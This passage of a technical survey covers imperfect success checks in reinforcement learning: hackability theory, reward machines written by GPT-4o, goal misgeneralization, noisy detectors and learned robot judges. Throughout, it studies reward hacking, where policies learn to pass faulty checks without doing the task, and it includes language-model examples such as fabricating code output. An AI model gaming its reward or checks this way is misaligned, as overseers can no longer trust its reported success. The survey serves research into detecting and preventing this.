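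The outcome also depends on how long each route takes if slower routes earn less. Suppose the accidental route takes longer and earns 0.9 instead of 1. Under Brun and Sun's formula, the ratio of accident to task after k rounds is 10 × 0.9ᵏ. The task becomes more common after 22 rounds, and after 44 it is about ten times as common as the accident. But if the accident is a shortcut and the task earns 0.9, the ratio reaches about 100:1 after 22 rounds. Shortcuts are a particular concern in MiniGrid, where the standard reward is higher for finishing sooner.

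A softmax gradient shifts probability away from an accident more slowly when the accident earns less than the task. If the accident earns 0.9 and the task earns 1, the accident's score still rises about nine times as fast as the task's at first. The accident's probability relative to the task's starts to shrink only when the average reward is close to 0.9, where the accident has almost no advantage over the average. By then the task may be so rare that a training run with limited attempts hardly ever samples it.

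### Why random errors are less dangerous

In the worked example, the check accepts every true success and only 1% of failed attempts. Rad and colleagues summarise a checker by the difference between these two rates, known as Youden's index, which is 0.99 here. In their model, training with an index above zero reaches the same final accuracy as training with a perfect checker, only more slowly, yet most of the accepted attempts in the example are false.

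Rad and colleagues, however, assume random errors. If the check accepted each failed attempt with a 1% chance, whatever the agent did, wrong behaviour would earn at most 0.01 on average, while completing the task would earn 1. In the example, one wrong behaviour earns 1 every time, so the agent can learn to repeat it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of language-model training, concludes that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. Random errors can still lower the final result when the training budget is limited.

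### What "hackable" means

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when raising a substitute reward, or proxy, can lower the true one. Let V₁(π) and V₂(π) be the expected returns of policy π under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

V₁(π) < V₁(π′) and V₂(π) > V₂(π′).

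Otherwise the pair is unhackable. Two reward functions are equivalent if they rank the policies in the same order. A reward function is trivial if it gives every policy the same value.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each room. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable if the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth 2 together.

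The main theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, in which every state is reachable. Rewards depend only on the current state and action, so a check that relies on a record needs that record in the state. The policies choose actions with probabilities that depend only on the current state. If the set of policies contains an open set, meaning it includes some policy and every policy sufficiently similar to it, then any two non-trivial reward functions that are unhackable on the set are equivalent on it. The set of all such policies meets this condition, as do the sets of nearly optimal and nearly deterministic policies.

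Expected return is a weighted sum of how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. If two reward functions weight these visits in different directions, any policy in an open set of policies can be changed slightly, without leaving the set, so that one return rises and the other falls.

For a yes-or-no check, ignoring discounting, the return from the check is the probability that it passes, P(C), and the return from the task is the probability that the task is done, P(G). Random errors with a positive Youden's index keep all policies in the same order, so the check is equivalent to the task and unhackable. A false acceptance that the agent can produce at will generally makes the check hackable, however rare it is at first. A policy with 5% accidents and 0.05% true successes scores higher on the check than the untrained policy in the example, which does the task twice as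 often.

The theorem applies to both false acceptances and false rejections. A check that makes only false rejections is still hackable, because an agent could do the task more often in the accepted way while doing it less often overall. But an agent with a perfect score on such a check does the task every time, whereas an agent could get a perfect score on a check with false acceptances without ever doing the task.

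The theorem also doesn't predict what training will do. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", and the reward-scaled update in the example raises true success even though the check is hackable. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a definition closer to the outcome of training. It counts a policy as reward hacking if the policy was optimised for the proxy and has a lower true reward than a chosen base policy. If the base is the untrained policy, the reward-scaled update never produces a policy that meets this definition, but the softmax gradient eventually does.

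The result also changes when the set of policies is finite, such as the set of all deterministic policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that for every reward function there is then another, neither trivial nor equivalent to it, that forms an unhackable pair with it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition for this result, which now requires that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. The existence of such a pair does not make any particular check safe. Suppose the policies and the environment are deterministic and there is one starting state, so each policy always produces the same outcome. A check is then hackable only if one policy produces a false acceptance and another produces a false rejection. A check with only false acceptances therefore counts as unhackable, even though an agent could switch from doing the task to faking it without losing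 reward.

### Four uses of the same verdict

Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 ways to judge robot behaviour, distinguish four uses of a verdict:

| Use | Where the attempts or actions come from | What an error can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | A fixed collection, made without access to the verdict | The policy trains on failures |
| Ranking policies | Attempts not chosen to exploit the check | A worse policy looks better |
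| Training reward | A policy that searches for high scores | The policy passes the check without doing the task |
| Runtime gating, or allowing and blocking actions | A running policy, often with milliseconds to decide | Damage to hardware |

Filtering and ranking can tolerate some errors in the check because no policy is being trained to exploit them. In a collection where 80% of attempts do the task and 1% are false acceptances, only 1.2% of the accepted attempts are wrong. The worked example has the same 1% of false acceptances, but 91% of its accepted attempts are wrong because true successes are so rare. Wan and colleagues therefore ask for separate counts of false acceptances and false rejections as well as average accuracy. Filtering becomes a form of training reward once a policy repeatedly generates new attempts and trains on the accepted ones.

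Suppose a check wrongly rejects 10% of successes and wrongly accepts 5% of failures, whichever policy produced them. Policies with true success rates of 60% and 50% would score 56% and 47.5%, so the check would still rank them correctly. That order can reverse if one policy has learned to produce failures that the check accepts. This risk exists on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, because the success check used to rank policies there is also the training reward for some of them.

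Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of Goodhart's law helps to separate these cases. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to become less reliable when people use it as a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that regressional Goodhart arises because the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated. If a researcher picks the best of 20 policies from noisy scores, the winner's score will probably be too high, but the choice may still be good. Extremal Goodhart arises when optimisation goes beyond the range in which the correlation held. A training reward is exposed to extremal Goodhart because the policy can move towards behaviour that was almost absent when someone tested the check.

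Runtime gating has less room for error because a single bad action can cause harm. If a gate lets a dangerous action through in one of every 1,000 decisions, independently each time, the chance of at least one getting through over 1,000 decisions is 63%. A policy trained with the gate in place may also learn which dangerous actions the gate allows.

### Why the error rate changes during training

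Before training, the check in the worked example accepts 1% of the attempts that do not complete the task. After the reward-scaled update, the same check accepts every attempt that does not complete the task, because the only wrong behaviour left is the one that passes.

Egashira and colleagues measured this change with an arithmetic checker that also accepted answers close to the correct one. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every attempt then earned the full reward, and learning stalled. The researchers then halved the range of accepted errors, allowing only those above the correct answer or only those below it. This stricter checker made fewer mistakes at the start but led to worse results, probably because it pushed the model's answers in one direction.

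The effect of a false acceptance also depends on the behaviour that comes with it. When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the model added the word and mostly kept its sound reasoning. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker, according to Gupta and Joshi's review. When the word was "python", the model wrote code and made up the code's output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

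Not every gap grows in this way. In another study in the review, incomplete tests for programming exercises accepted some wrong programs, but the share of false acceptances did not increase over 800 training steps, and accuracy on separate problems was unaffected.

Statistical guarantees have the same weakness as a measured error rate. A developer can test a learned judge on attempts with known outcomes and add a margin wide enough to cover, for example, 95% of its errors. Wan and colleagues explain that the margin keeps this coverage on later attempts only if they come from the same pool as the test attempts. Training the policy against the judge changes the pool, so the developer would have to repeat the measurement after each round of training. Wan and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's error on attempts from the first and last versions of the policy, labelled the same way. They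 found that controlled measurements of this problem come mostly from language models, and that robotics still lacks a shared benchmark for it.

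## Training experiments: what agents learn from state checks

When state checks match the task well, rewarding subgoals can take an agent from never solving a task to solving it almost every time. The clearest examples are the ARM-FM experiments, in which GPT-4o wrote the reward machines. In robotics, other researchers have had good results with a single reward for the final outcome. Which approach works better depends mainly on how often the policy succeeds before training with these rewards starts.

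### The ARM-FM results

Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained their MiniGrid agents with DQN (deep Q-network), an algorithm that estimates the return from each action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. They compared agents guided by a reward machine with plain DQN agents and with DQN agents that received a curiosity bonus, an extra reward for reaching situations that the agent's model predicts poorly. They also tried ReAct, in which a language model writes out its reasoning as it chooses actions.

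The first experiments used DoorKey at several grid sizes, on a fixed map and on maps that changed every episode. Later ones used tasks that need longer sequences of actions. In UnlockToUnlock, the agent needs one key to reach the room with a second key, which opens the door to the goal room. In BlockedUnlockPickup, it must move a ball out of the way, fetch a key, unlock a door and pick up a box. Outside MiniGrid, the experiments used the diamond task in Craftium and five Meta-World tasks, with other learning algorithms suited to those simulators.

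| Task | With the reward machine | Without it | Human correction to the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | Highest reward at every size | Lower reward at every size | None |
| UnlockToUnlock | Near-perfect reward | No progress | Not reported |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | Near-perfect reward | No progress | None |
| KeyCorridor | Near-perfect reward | No progress | More intermediate rewards |
| Craftium diamond | Completes the whole sequence | Minimal progress | None |
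| Meta-World | Higher success on most tasks | Lower success on most tasks | Different reward sizes |

Each result is an average over three training runs, which is too few to establish a small difference. But on the hardest MiniGrid tasks, one agent reached near-perfect reward and the others never began to learn. None of the other agents received subgoal rewards in a simpler form, such as a fixed bonus for completing each step of the task, so the results show that subgoal checks help but not that a reward machine is needed to use them.

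The Meta-World results are weaker. On the task of placing a puck on a shelf, the arm reached a high success rate after the researchers tuned the training settings more carefully. Adding a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states also improved results on most tasks. In a simulator with continuous movements, an arm may need to explore a lot before it reaches the first subgoal, and the machine's rewards can't help it until then.

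### Subgoals first, then success

For UnlockToUnlock, Creus Castanyer and colleagues plotted the machine's reward and the task success rate during training. The machine's reward rose first, as the agent learned to collect keys and open doors. The success rate rose sharply only after the agent could reliably complete the machine's sequence.

The machine itself probably causes part of this lag. In its last stage, it gives 0.3 if the agent enters the goal room and 1 if the agent picks up the ball, and either event ends the machine's run. Because the agent has to enter the room before it can reach the ball, it normally gets the 0.3 and the machine stops, leaving only the environment's own reward for the final step. By then the agent is close to the ball, so it can find this reward by chance far more easily than it could from the starting room.

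The curve also shows why a rising subgoal reward is poor evidence of success. For part of training, the agent collected most of the machine's rewards but still failed most of its attempts, so judging it by total reward alone would have overestimated its performance.

### Where people had to step in

In ARM-FM, one copy of GPT-4o writes a machine and another criticises it over several rounds, and a person can take over as critic in any round. The DoorKey machine was ready after three rounds without human corrections. But for UnlockPickup, as the section on rewards described, a person had to point out that the agent might drop the key.

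The first KeyCorridor machine gave too few rewards for the agent to learn from. A person advised the model to "define intermediate rewards" and suggested crossing doors or entering new rooms as signs of progress. This may be why the final machine contains checks that are true only while the agent stands in a doorway.

In Meta-World, the arm learned to grasp the object but didn't move it to its target. The problem was the size of the rewards. A person judged the events appropriate and changed only the reward values for some of them. After earning the reward for grasping, an arm may stay still if moving risks a penalty for dropping the object and the arm has little or no experience of the larger reward at the target.

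A careful reader could have found the missing transition in UnlockPickup without training an agent. The Meta-World problem is harder to find by reading, because every check was correct and the stages were in a sensible order, so someone had to look at what the arm learned.

The Craftium machine, which nobody corrected, also has an error in its printed specification. It moves through separate stages for wood, stone, iron and diamond, but the reward list attaches all four rewards to the move from the first stage to the second. Read literally, the list would reward the agent only for the wood. The agent learned the full sequence, so the training code may have interpreted the list as intended.

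### A thousand machines judged by another model

Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested model-written machines on a larger scale, using 1,000 tasks from XLand-MiniGrid, a grid world that generates tasks by combining rules and goals. They asked open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families to write a machine, the Python checks and the instructions for each task. Larger models did better, and Qwen3-32B was among the most reliable. Mistral-Small was better at writing a valid machine than at writing correct checks, so a valid machine can still have checks that don't work.

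Another language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, judged whether the 1,000 machines were correct, and no person corrected any of them. The judge wrote none of the machines, but it belongs to the same family as one of the strongest models that did, and it might miss the same mistakes. The scores therefore measure how often the judge accepted the code, which could differ from how often the code was right.

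A researcher could test generated goal checks more directly in XLand-MiniGrid, which defines its goals formally, with conditions such as "the agent holds object a" or "objects a and b are on neighbouring tiles". The researcher would run a generated check and the simulator's own test on the same states and count the disagreements. This kind of test is uncommon in robotics. Wan and colleagues found that developers of model-written checking code either rank it by a task metric or only test whether it runs.

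### Rewards and information

A reward machine gives an agent extra rewards and the current stage of the task, which may contain information that is hard to work out from the agent's observations. Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested the effects of the rewards and the stage separately by training a single agent on up to ten XLand-MiniGrid tasks at once. The agent learned little from the stage encoding alone. With only the machine's rewards, it learned something but struggled as the number of tasks grew. With both, it kept a high success rate on all ten. In this setting, though, the stage also helps to show which task the agent should be doing, so it may help less on a single task than these results suggest.

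Camacho, Varley and colleagues (2021) studied the same question earlier, on single robotics tasks. In *Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation*, they trained a simulated arm to stack and sort blocks using images from a camera above the table. Hard-coded checks detected facts such as whether the gripper held a block. The researchers built the reward machines from demonstrations and used potential-based rewards.

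One task was to stack one red block on another. The agent should pick up a block if both are on the table, and place the block it is holding if only one is on the table. The agent that received the shaped rewards but not the stage often confused these two situations. With both blocks on the table, the correct values were 0 for the best pick and −0.147 for the best place. This agent estimated −0.073 and −0.090, which are almost the same, while the agent that also received the stage estimated −0.021 and −0.152.

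Camacho and colleagues then made the blocks change colour whenever the gripper was holding one. With this cue, the arm that wasn't given the task stage learned just as well as the arm that was. Before the change, it had received suitable rewards but had trouble telling from the image which step came next.

The difference was larger on a longer task, placing three coloured blocks in their designated bins. The arm with both the stage and the shaped rewards learned a good policy in 2,000 training steps. With shaped rewards alone it took 10,000, and with the stage alone it never learned one.

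### When necessary subgoals earn nothing

The number of rewarded actions is a poor guide to a task's difficulty. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) shows this on a small map with 101 possible moves between states, three of which earn a reward. Removing four unrewarded moves raised the proportion of rewarded moves from 3/101 to 3/97, but an agent moving at random then reached the exit less often.

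They argue that it matters more whether the steps every successful agent must take are rewarded. They treat a task as a graph, with states as points and actions as arrows between them. A bottleneck is a smallest set of arrows whose removal would cut every route from the start to the goal. It has zero-incentive dynamics if none of those arrows gives more than the base reward, which is usually zero. Opening the door in DoorKey is such a bottleneck when the agent is rewarded only for reaching the green square.

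The experiments use a grid world in which several agents must cross coloured laser beams to reach the exits. An agent can safely block a beam of its own colour so that the others can pass, but dies if it walks into a beam of another colour. Collecting a gem or reaching an exit gives a reward of 1, a death gives −1 and ends the episode, and crossing a beam gives no reward.

On a map with four agents and three lasers, Molinghen and Lenaerts trained five algorithms for 4 million steps, with 16 runs each. Two of them, MASER and HAVEN, look for subgoals on their own but did no better than VDN, a simpler method for training a team. After the researchers added potential-based rewards for crossing the lasers, all five algorithms learned to complete the task. Molinghen and Lenaerts suspect that MASER and HAVEN can identify a subgoal only if it already earns a reward. If so, they help least on tasks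 where nobody has written a check for the subgoals.

On a map with two lasers, the researchers also delayed the reward for each crossing by zero to four steps and trained VDN 30 times. The sooner the reward came, the better the policies the agents learned, although the number of rewards was the same.

Discounting is unlikely to explain much of this. At the discount factor of 0.95 that the researchers used on the larger map, a four-step delay reduces a reward's value by only 19%. A more likely reason is that VDN passes value back one step at a time, so a delayed reward takes longer to reach the action that earned it. Early in training, the agents also make several nearly random moves during the delay, and any of these can appear to have caused the reward.

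A state check that becomes true late, such as `opened_red_door` in KeyCorridor, creates the same kind of delay.

### Training on the final result alone

In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action (VLA) model without subgoal rewards. A VLA model is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. The model first learned to imitate demonstrations. It then practised in a simulator, where an attempt earned 1 if it passed the simulator's success check and 0 otherwise.

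Li and colleagues trained the model with a version of GRPO, which compares attempts within a group. Groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails provide no useful comparison, so they discarded those groups and kept sampling until they had enough mixed ones. They also made the model's actions more random during training so that it would try more varied solutions.

| Tasks | Success after imitation | Success after reinforcement learning |
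|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, 50 demonstrations per task | 91.0% | 99.1% |
| LIBERO, one demonstration per task | 48.9% | 96.9% |
| LIBERO-Long only, one demonstration per task | 17.3% | 91.7% |
| RoboTwin 1.0, four two-armed tasks | 39.8% | 70.4% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, twelve two-armed tasks | 38.3% | 68.8% |
| Four tasks on real robots | 17.5% | 38.5% |

With one demonstration per task and practice in the simulator, the model did better on LIBERO than after imitating 50 demonstrations per task without practice. The same kind of check supplied both the reward and the score in these simulated tests, so the real-robot tests are more independent evidence. The model had trained only in simulation, and practice there more than doubled its success rate on the real robot across 50 trials of each task, although it still failed most trials.

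Practice also led the model to solutions that were not in the demonstrations. In one task, every demonstration showed the robot grasping a can, lifting it and setting it down next to a pot, but after practice the robot pushed the can there instead. Pushing is a legitimate shortcut if the instruction only asks for the can to be next to the pot, but counting it as a success is a false acceptance if the user wanted the can lifted, perhaps because the real table has an obstacle on it.

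The method needs a starting policy that sometimes succeeds. Li and colleagues report that training failed completely when the initial success rate was 0% and brought negligible gains when it was below 5%. The original VLA model scored 0% on LIBERO, so even the version with the least data needed one demonstration per task before reinforcement learning could begin.

A single success label can also give step-by-step guidance if another network learns to predict the outcome. *π∗0.6* (2025) assigns a reward of −1 to each step of an episode except the last, which receives 0 for success or a large penalty for failure. A network trained on the reward totals learns to estimate how many steps remain until success. This estimate measures progress without subgoal checks, but it can be wrong in ways that a written check would not be.

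### Choosing between them

The initial success rate matters so much because it determines how often a training group contains both successes and failures to compare. With eight independent attempts per group, a policy that succeeds 17.3% of the time, as the one-demonstration model did on LIBERO-Long, produces both in 78% of groups. That share falls to 34% at a 5% success rate and 0.8% at a 0.1% success rate. By this arithmetic alone, a policy at 5% should still learn, though slowly, so the threshold that Li and colleagues found probably has other causes too.

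Subgoal rewards should therefore work better than a reward for the final result alone when the agent starts untrained, every successful route passes through known steps, and a check can detect those steps reliably. DoorKey meets all three conditions. Rewarding only the final result should work better when demonstrations or earlier training have already made success fairly common, especially if there are several good ways to do the task. In the ARM-FM experiments, agents that started untrained generally did better with subgoal rewards than with the final reward alone. None of the experiments described here makes the same comparison from a policy that already succeeds fairly often, so the advantage of the final reward in that case is inferred from separate results.

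The can and the pot show what a subgoal reward might have prevented. GPT-4o's Meta-World reward machine gives its final reward only after the arm has grasped the object. An arm that pushed the object to the target would get 0.2 for approaching it and the environment's own reward, but would miss the machine's rewards for grasping, bringing the object near the goal and finishing. Training with this machine would therefore favour grasping even where pushing worked better.

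A designer can also combine the approaches by rewarding subgoals until the agent sometimes succeeds, then removing those rewards. The agent would start the second phase with a policy influenced by the subgoals, but it could still find a better route.

### Keys and chests: a correct check and the wrong habit

An agent can learn the wrong behaviour even if the check is right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents in mazes with keys and chests. An agent picks up any key it reaches, and opens any chest it reaches if it has an unused key. It is rewarded for opening chests but not for collecting keys.

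The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In the test mazes, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen.

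Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent remains capable in the new environment but behaves as if it had a different goal. They suggest that gathering keys was easier to learn because the agent came across keys more often than it opened chests, and the two were correlated in training.

The reward check worked correctly in both sets of mazes, so rewriting it would not have helped. The agent never received a reward for collecting a key, and in the test mazes the detours only delayed the rewards for chests. The training lacked mazes in which collecting every key was a mistake.

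Scoring the agent with its original reward distinguishes the two problems. An agent that exploits a faulty check scores high without doing the task, while one that has misgeneralized scores low in the new environment. An ordinary evaluation is therefore enough to detect misgeneralization, provided it is run in the new environment and not just in the training mazes.

More varied training can prevent the problem. In CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin is normally at the far right, agents learned to run right and ignore a coin placed elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced this behavior. Similarly, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to go for coins anywhere in the level.

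In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the keys-and-chests task with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training mazes, and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test mazes. With ordinary training, agents gathered too many keys unless at least about 10% of the training mazes resembled the test mazes.

The researchers then tried choosing training mazes by regret, the difference between the best possible return in a maze and the return the agent gets. An agent that wastes time on keys has high regret in mazes with few chests, so the method shows it more of those. When the program calculated the best possible return exactly, agents learned the intended behaviour even if only one in 100,000 of the original mazes had surplus keys. But one version of the method, which estimated the best return from the agent's past attempts, did worse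 than ordinary training. The agent seldom did well in mazes with few chests, so the estimates there were too low and the method did not pick those mazes often enough.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is reliable in the unusual mazes the method selects. If a state check is wrong in those mazes, selecting them more often will train the agent on the mistake.

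## Learned reward models and noisy detectors: how often they judge correctly

A real robot has no `env.carrying` variable, so a camera system, another sensor or a person must determine whether the key is in the gripper, and any of them can be wrong. Wan and colleagues attribute the difficulty to object positions, which a simulator's physics engine gives exactly but a robot's perception can only estimate. Robot developers therefore either run a reward machine on imperfect detectors or have a neural network judge a recording of the attempt. Even a detector with a small error rate can cause errors in a reward machine. In a 2026 comparison of 13 networks, the best one misjudged about one attempt in four.

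### One false report in 50 steps

Suppose a detector wrongly reports "key held" in 2% of the steps in which the agent has no key. If its errors at different steps are independent, the chance of at least one false report in 50 steps is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

A 2% error rate matters more in a reward machine than in a check that runs once at the end of an episode, where it would have little effect. A reward machine runs its checks after every step and uses the result to set its current stage, so one error can spoil the rest of the episode. If the machine wrongly moves to "key held" and has no way back, it directs the agent to a door the agent cannot open.

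GPT-4o's DoorKey machine would usually recover from this error, because `not_has_key` would probably return true on the next step and take back the 0.2. But the machine has no transition out of "door open", so a single false report of an open door while the agent holds the key would send the agent to look for the green square with the door still locked.

Requiring two positive reports in a row would cut the chance of a false "key held" in 50 steps from 64% to about 2%. This works only if the errors are independent, but a camera-based detector that misclassifies a shadow as a key will probably do the same in the next frame.

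### Gold, pyrite and repeated digging

*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies reward machines that depend on noisy detectors. An ordinary labelling function returns the set of propositions that are true at a step, while a noisy one returns a probability for each proposition, such as 0.6 for "the robot has just dug up gold".

The main example in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a mining robot on a small grid. It must dig up gold, which lies in the four squares on the right-hand edge, and take it to a depot. Visiting the depot ends the episode, with a reward of 1 if the robot has gold. The robot knows which square it is in but can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite, which is worthless. One square contains pyrite, but the robot's detector gives it a 0.6 probability of containing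 gold.

The simplest way to use these probabilities is thresholding, which treats any proposition with a probability of at least 0.5 as true. The robot digs in the pyrite square, the machine wrongly moves to the "has gold" stage, and the robot goes to the depot and fails. The estimated stage doesn't record that the reading was doubtful, and every later estimate builds on that stage.

An alternative is to keep a probability for each stage. If the robot has gold with probability p before a dig, and the detector gives the dig a probability q of producing gold, the updated probability is

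p + (1 − p)q.

After one dig in the pyrite square, the probability that the agent has gold is 0.6. An agent given this probability instead of a definite stage can learn to dig elsewhere before risking a trip to the depot.

The formula assumes, however, that every dig is a new chance to find gold. A second dig in the same square raises the probability to 0.84 and a third to about 0.94, although the square will produce the same mineral every time. In the 2022 experiments, agents that used this update did poorly and usually dug repeatedly in one square. Each move carried a penalty of 0.05, which may have made digging again more attractive than walking to a better square. Agents did much better with an update that accounted for each square always yielding the same mineral, but that version is hard to apply outside small problems in which a program can list every state.

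Two other tasks show how each method can fail when the agent cannot see everything:

- In Traffic Light, an agent must drive through an intersection without crossing on red, but it can only see forwards. If the light is green more often than red, thresholding concludes that it was green whenever the agent reverses through. The agent can therefore ignore the light by driving backwards.
- In Kitchen, each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already, and the agent can't see which ones are until it goes in. An agent that waits outside for ten steps and treats each step as new evidence arrives at a 98% probability that any given chore is done. The correct figure is still one in three.

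Li and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which has a memory of earlier steps, to predict the machine's stage from everything the agent had seen and done. In image-based versions of Traffic Light and Kitchen, agents using these predictions did about as well as agents given the true stage. Thresholding failed completely on Traffic Light, and so did the step-by-step probability update on Kitchen. The recurrent network needs the true stages as training examples, so it suits a robot that trains in a simulator and later works outside it.

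In this line of work, the detector only provides input to the policy. In the 2024 paper, correct labels still determine the reward during training, and Li and colleagues prove that in this case the choice of detector does not change which policy is best. A poor detector can make that policy harder to learn. If the detector also determines the reward, the proof no longer applies, and the agent can gain reward by exploiting the detector's mistakes.

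### Why a 99% sensor can be wrong a third of the time

How far to trust a sensor's positive report depends on both the sensor's error rates and how common the event is. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) describes each sensor by its sensitivity, the probability that it reports an event that occurred, and its specificity, the probability that it does not report the event when it did not occur. Bayes' rule combines these with the event's frequency to give the probability that a positive report is correct.

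*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* works through an example in the office grid, which has 108 cells, two of them with coffee machines. The coffee sensor has a sensitivity and a specificity of 99%. If the agent visited every cell once, the sensor would on average produce 1.98 correct reports and 1.06 false ones. The probability that a report is correct is therefore

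1.98 / (1.98 + 1.06) ≈ 65%.

If the agent stays in the cell and the program counts the same reading again as new evidence, the estimated probability that the agent has coffee rises to 88% and then 96%, much as it did for the pyrite.

Both papers also address a harder problem, where the program isn't given the reward machine and must infer it from noisy records of past episodes. In 2024, Parać and colleagues showed that agents in grid worlds could infer the machine and perform about as well as agents given one written by hand. The 2026 paper replaces the earlier tables of action values with neural networks and adds a continuous environment, in which the agent must touch moving coloured balls in a set order.

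In most of the 2026 experiments, only the sensor for the first required event was noisy. The researchers set its reports to be correct 100%, 90% or 80% of the time. Coffee machines were in only two of 108 cells, so even the 80% setting corresponds to an accurate sensor, with a sensitivity and specificity of about 99.5%.

At all three settings, agents learned to deliver coffee as reliably as those with the handwritten machine, but they took longer. An earlier method that ignores noise did well with perfect sensors and much worse with imperfect ones. At the 80% setting, agents did well when they had to visit up to three places in order, less well with four and far worse with five. If each necessary report has an 80% chance of being right, three reports are all right 51% of the time, and five are all right 33% of the time.

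Results were again sensitive to the choice of threshold. At the same setting, a threshold of 0.7 worked well, but a threshold of 0.9 rejected every report and the program could not learn a machine.

In the coffee task with noise in all the relevant sensors, agents with the correct handwritten reward machine did worse than agents with a learned one. At every step, there was a small probability of a false "coffee" and a false "office", and the program ended the episode once the total probability of having finished reached 0.5. This total rose more slowly with the learned machine. A reward machine that is correct for perfect checks may therefore need changes to work well with noisy ones.

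Neither machine led to the best performance when the researchers replaced the artificial sensors with classifiers trained on examples. These classifiers made different errors for different events, which is closer to how a real detector behaves. The method also assumes that the agent gets correct information about when an episode has ended and whether it reached the goal, perhaps from a person watching. On a real robot, that judgment is often the most expensive part, but a learned model can replace the person who makes it.

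### How a learned judge arrives at a score

**Human comparisons.** A person watches two short recordings and picks the better one. A network assigns a score to every step, and the totals R_A and R_B for the two recordings predict the person's choice, usually through the formula

P(A preferred) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)).

If the scores for recording A total 3 and those for the other recording total 2, the network predicts a 73% chance that the person will choose A. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. The agent then trains on the scores, and people compare some of its new attempts. Wan and colleagues credit Christiano and colleagues with establishing this loop. The prediction depends only on the difference between the totals, so adding 5 to the score of every step in two equally long recordings doesn't change it. The network can therefore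 rank attempts, but no particular score means "the key is held".

**Image–text similarity.** A model such as CLIP turns a picture and a sentence each into a list of numbers, and training on captioned images brings the lists of matching pairs closer together. The reward is the similarity between the current frame and a sentence describing the goal, usually measured by the cosine of the angle between their lists. Rocamonde and colleagues established this method for agents, without training the model further. The related method RoboCLIP compares a recording of the whole attempt with one demonstration video and gives a single reward at the end.

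**Questions about success.** A developer can give a vision-language model (VLM) the instruction and a series of frames, ask whether the robot succeeded, and use the answer as a reward of 0 or 1. TOPReward instead uses the probability that the model assigns to an affirmative answer. It recomputes this probability as the video gets longer, which gives a score throughout the attempt.

**Progress estimates.** A model can also estimate how much of the task is complete in each frame. One method, GVL, shuffles the frames before asking a VLM for a percentage for each, because a VLM that saw them in order could easily guess steadily rising numbers whatever the robot was doing. Other developers train a network to estimate progress, for example on curves from 0 to 1 that people draw while watching a recording.

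If the program gives the estimate itself as reward at every step, an agent may collect more reward by staying in a state that looks 90% finished than by finishing. Using the estimate as a potential in reward shaping avoids this.

OpenGVL tests how well these models estimate progress by comparing their output with the true order of the frames. A model could order the frames perfectly and still misjudge whether the task succeeded. For example, a robot that brings a peg to the edge of a hole and stops there also makes visible progress from frame to frame.

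### The image-similarity reward on MiniGrid

The CLIP reward that failed on DoorKey in Creus Castanyer and colleagues' experiments compared images with text. The failure is good evidence against that particular reward, but the CLIP and reward machine setups differed in more than how they measured progress.

CLIP was given one sentence describing the finished task, whereas the reward machine rewarded each stage and indicated to the policy which stage it had reached. A closer comparison would have given CLIP a sentence for each stage and the policy the same stage information. CLIP was also trained mainly on captioned web images, which look little like MiniGrid's flat coloured icons. And because CLIP only matches images to sentences, the result is only weak evidence of how newer models that can answer questions about an image would perform.

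In MiniGrid, a model that judges from images can at best match a direct state check, and it needs more computation. Learned judges are more useful where the environment has no state variable to check, and the most informative tests of them use recordings of robots.

### Thirteen judges on 2,197 robot attempts

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) contains 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and two simulated. The robot failed in 1,176 of them. Three quarters of these failures occurred naturally, and most of the rest were staged or constructed. Thirteen models each received the instruction and images and judged whether the attempt succeeded.

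The main measure is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes that the model accepts and the share of failures that it rejects. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0.50, regardless of how many attempts failed. The table shows seven of the models. The RoboFAC recordings contain staged errors, such as a bad grasp or a misplaced object, and the REASSEMBLE recordings show a robot arm assembling and taking apart small parts.

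| Model | Average over 13 sources | RoboFAC recordings | REASSEMBLE recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
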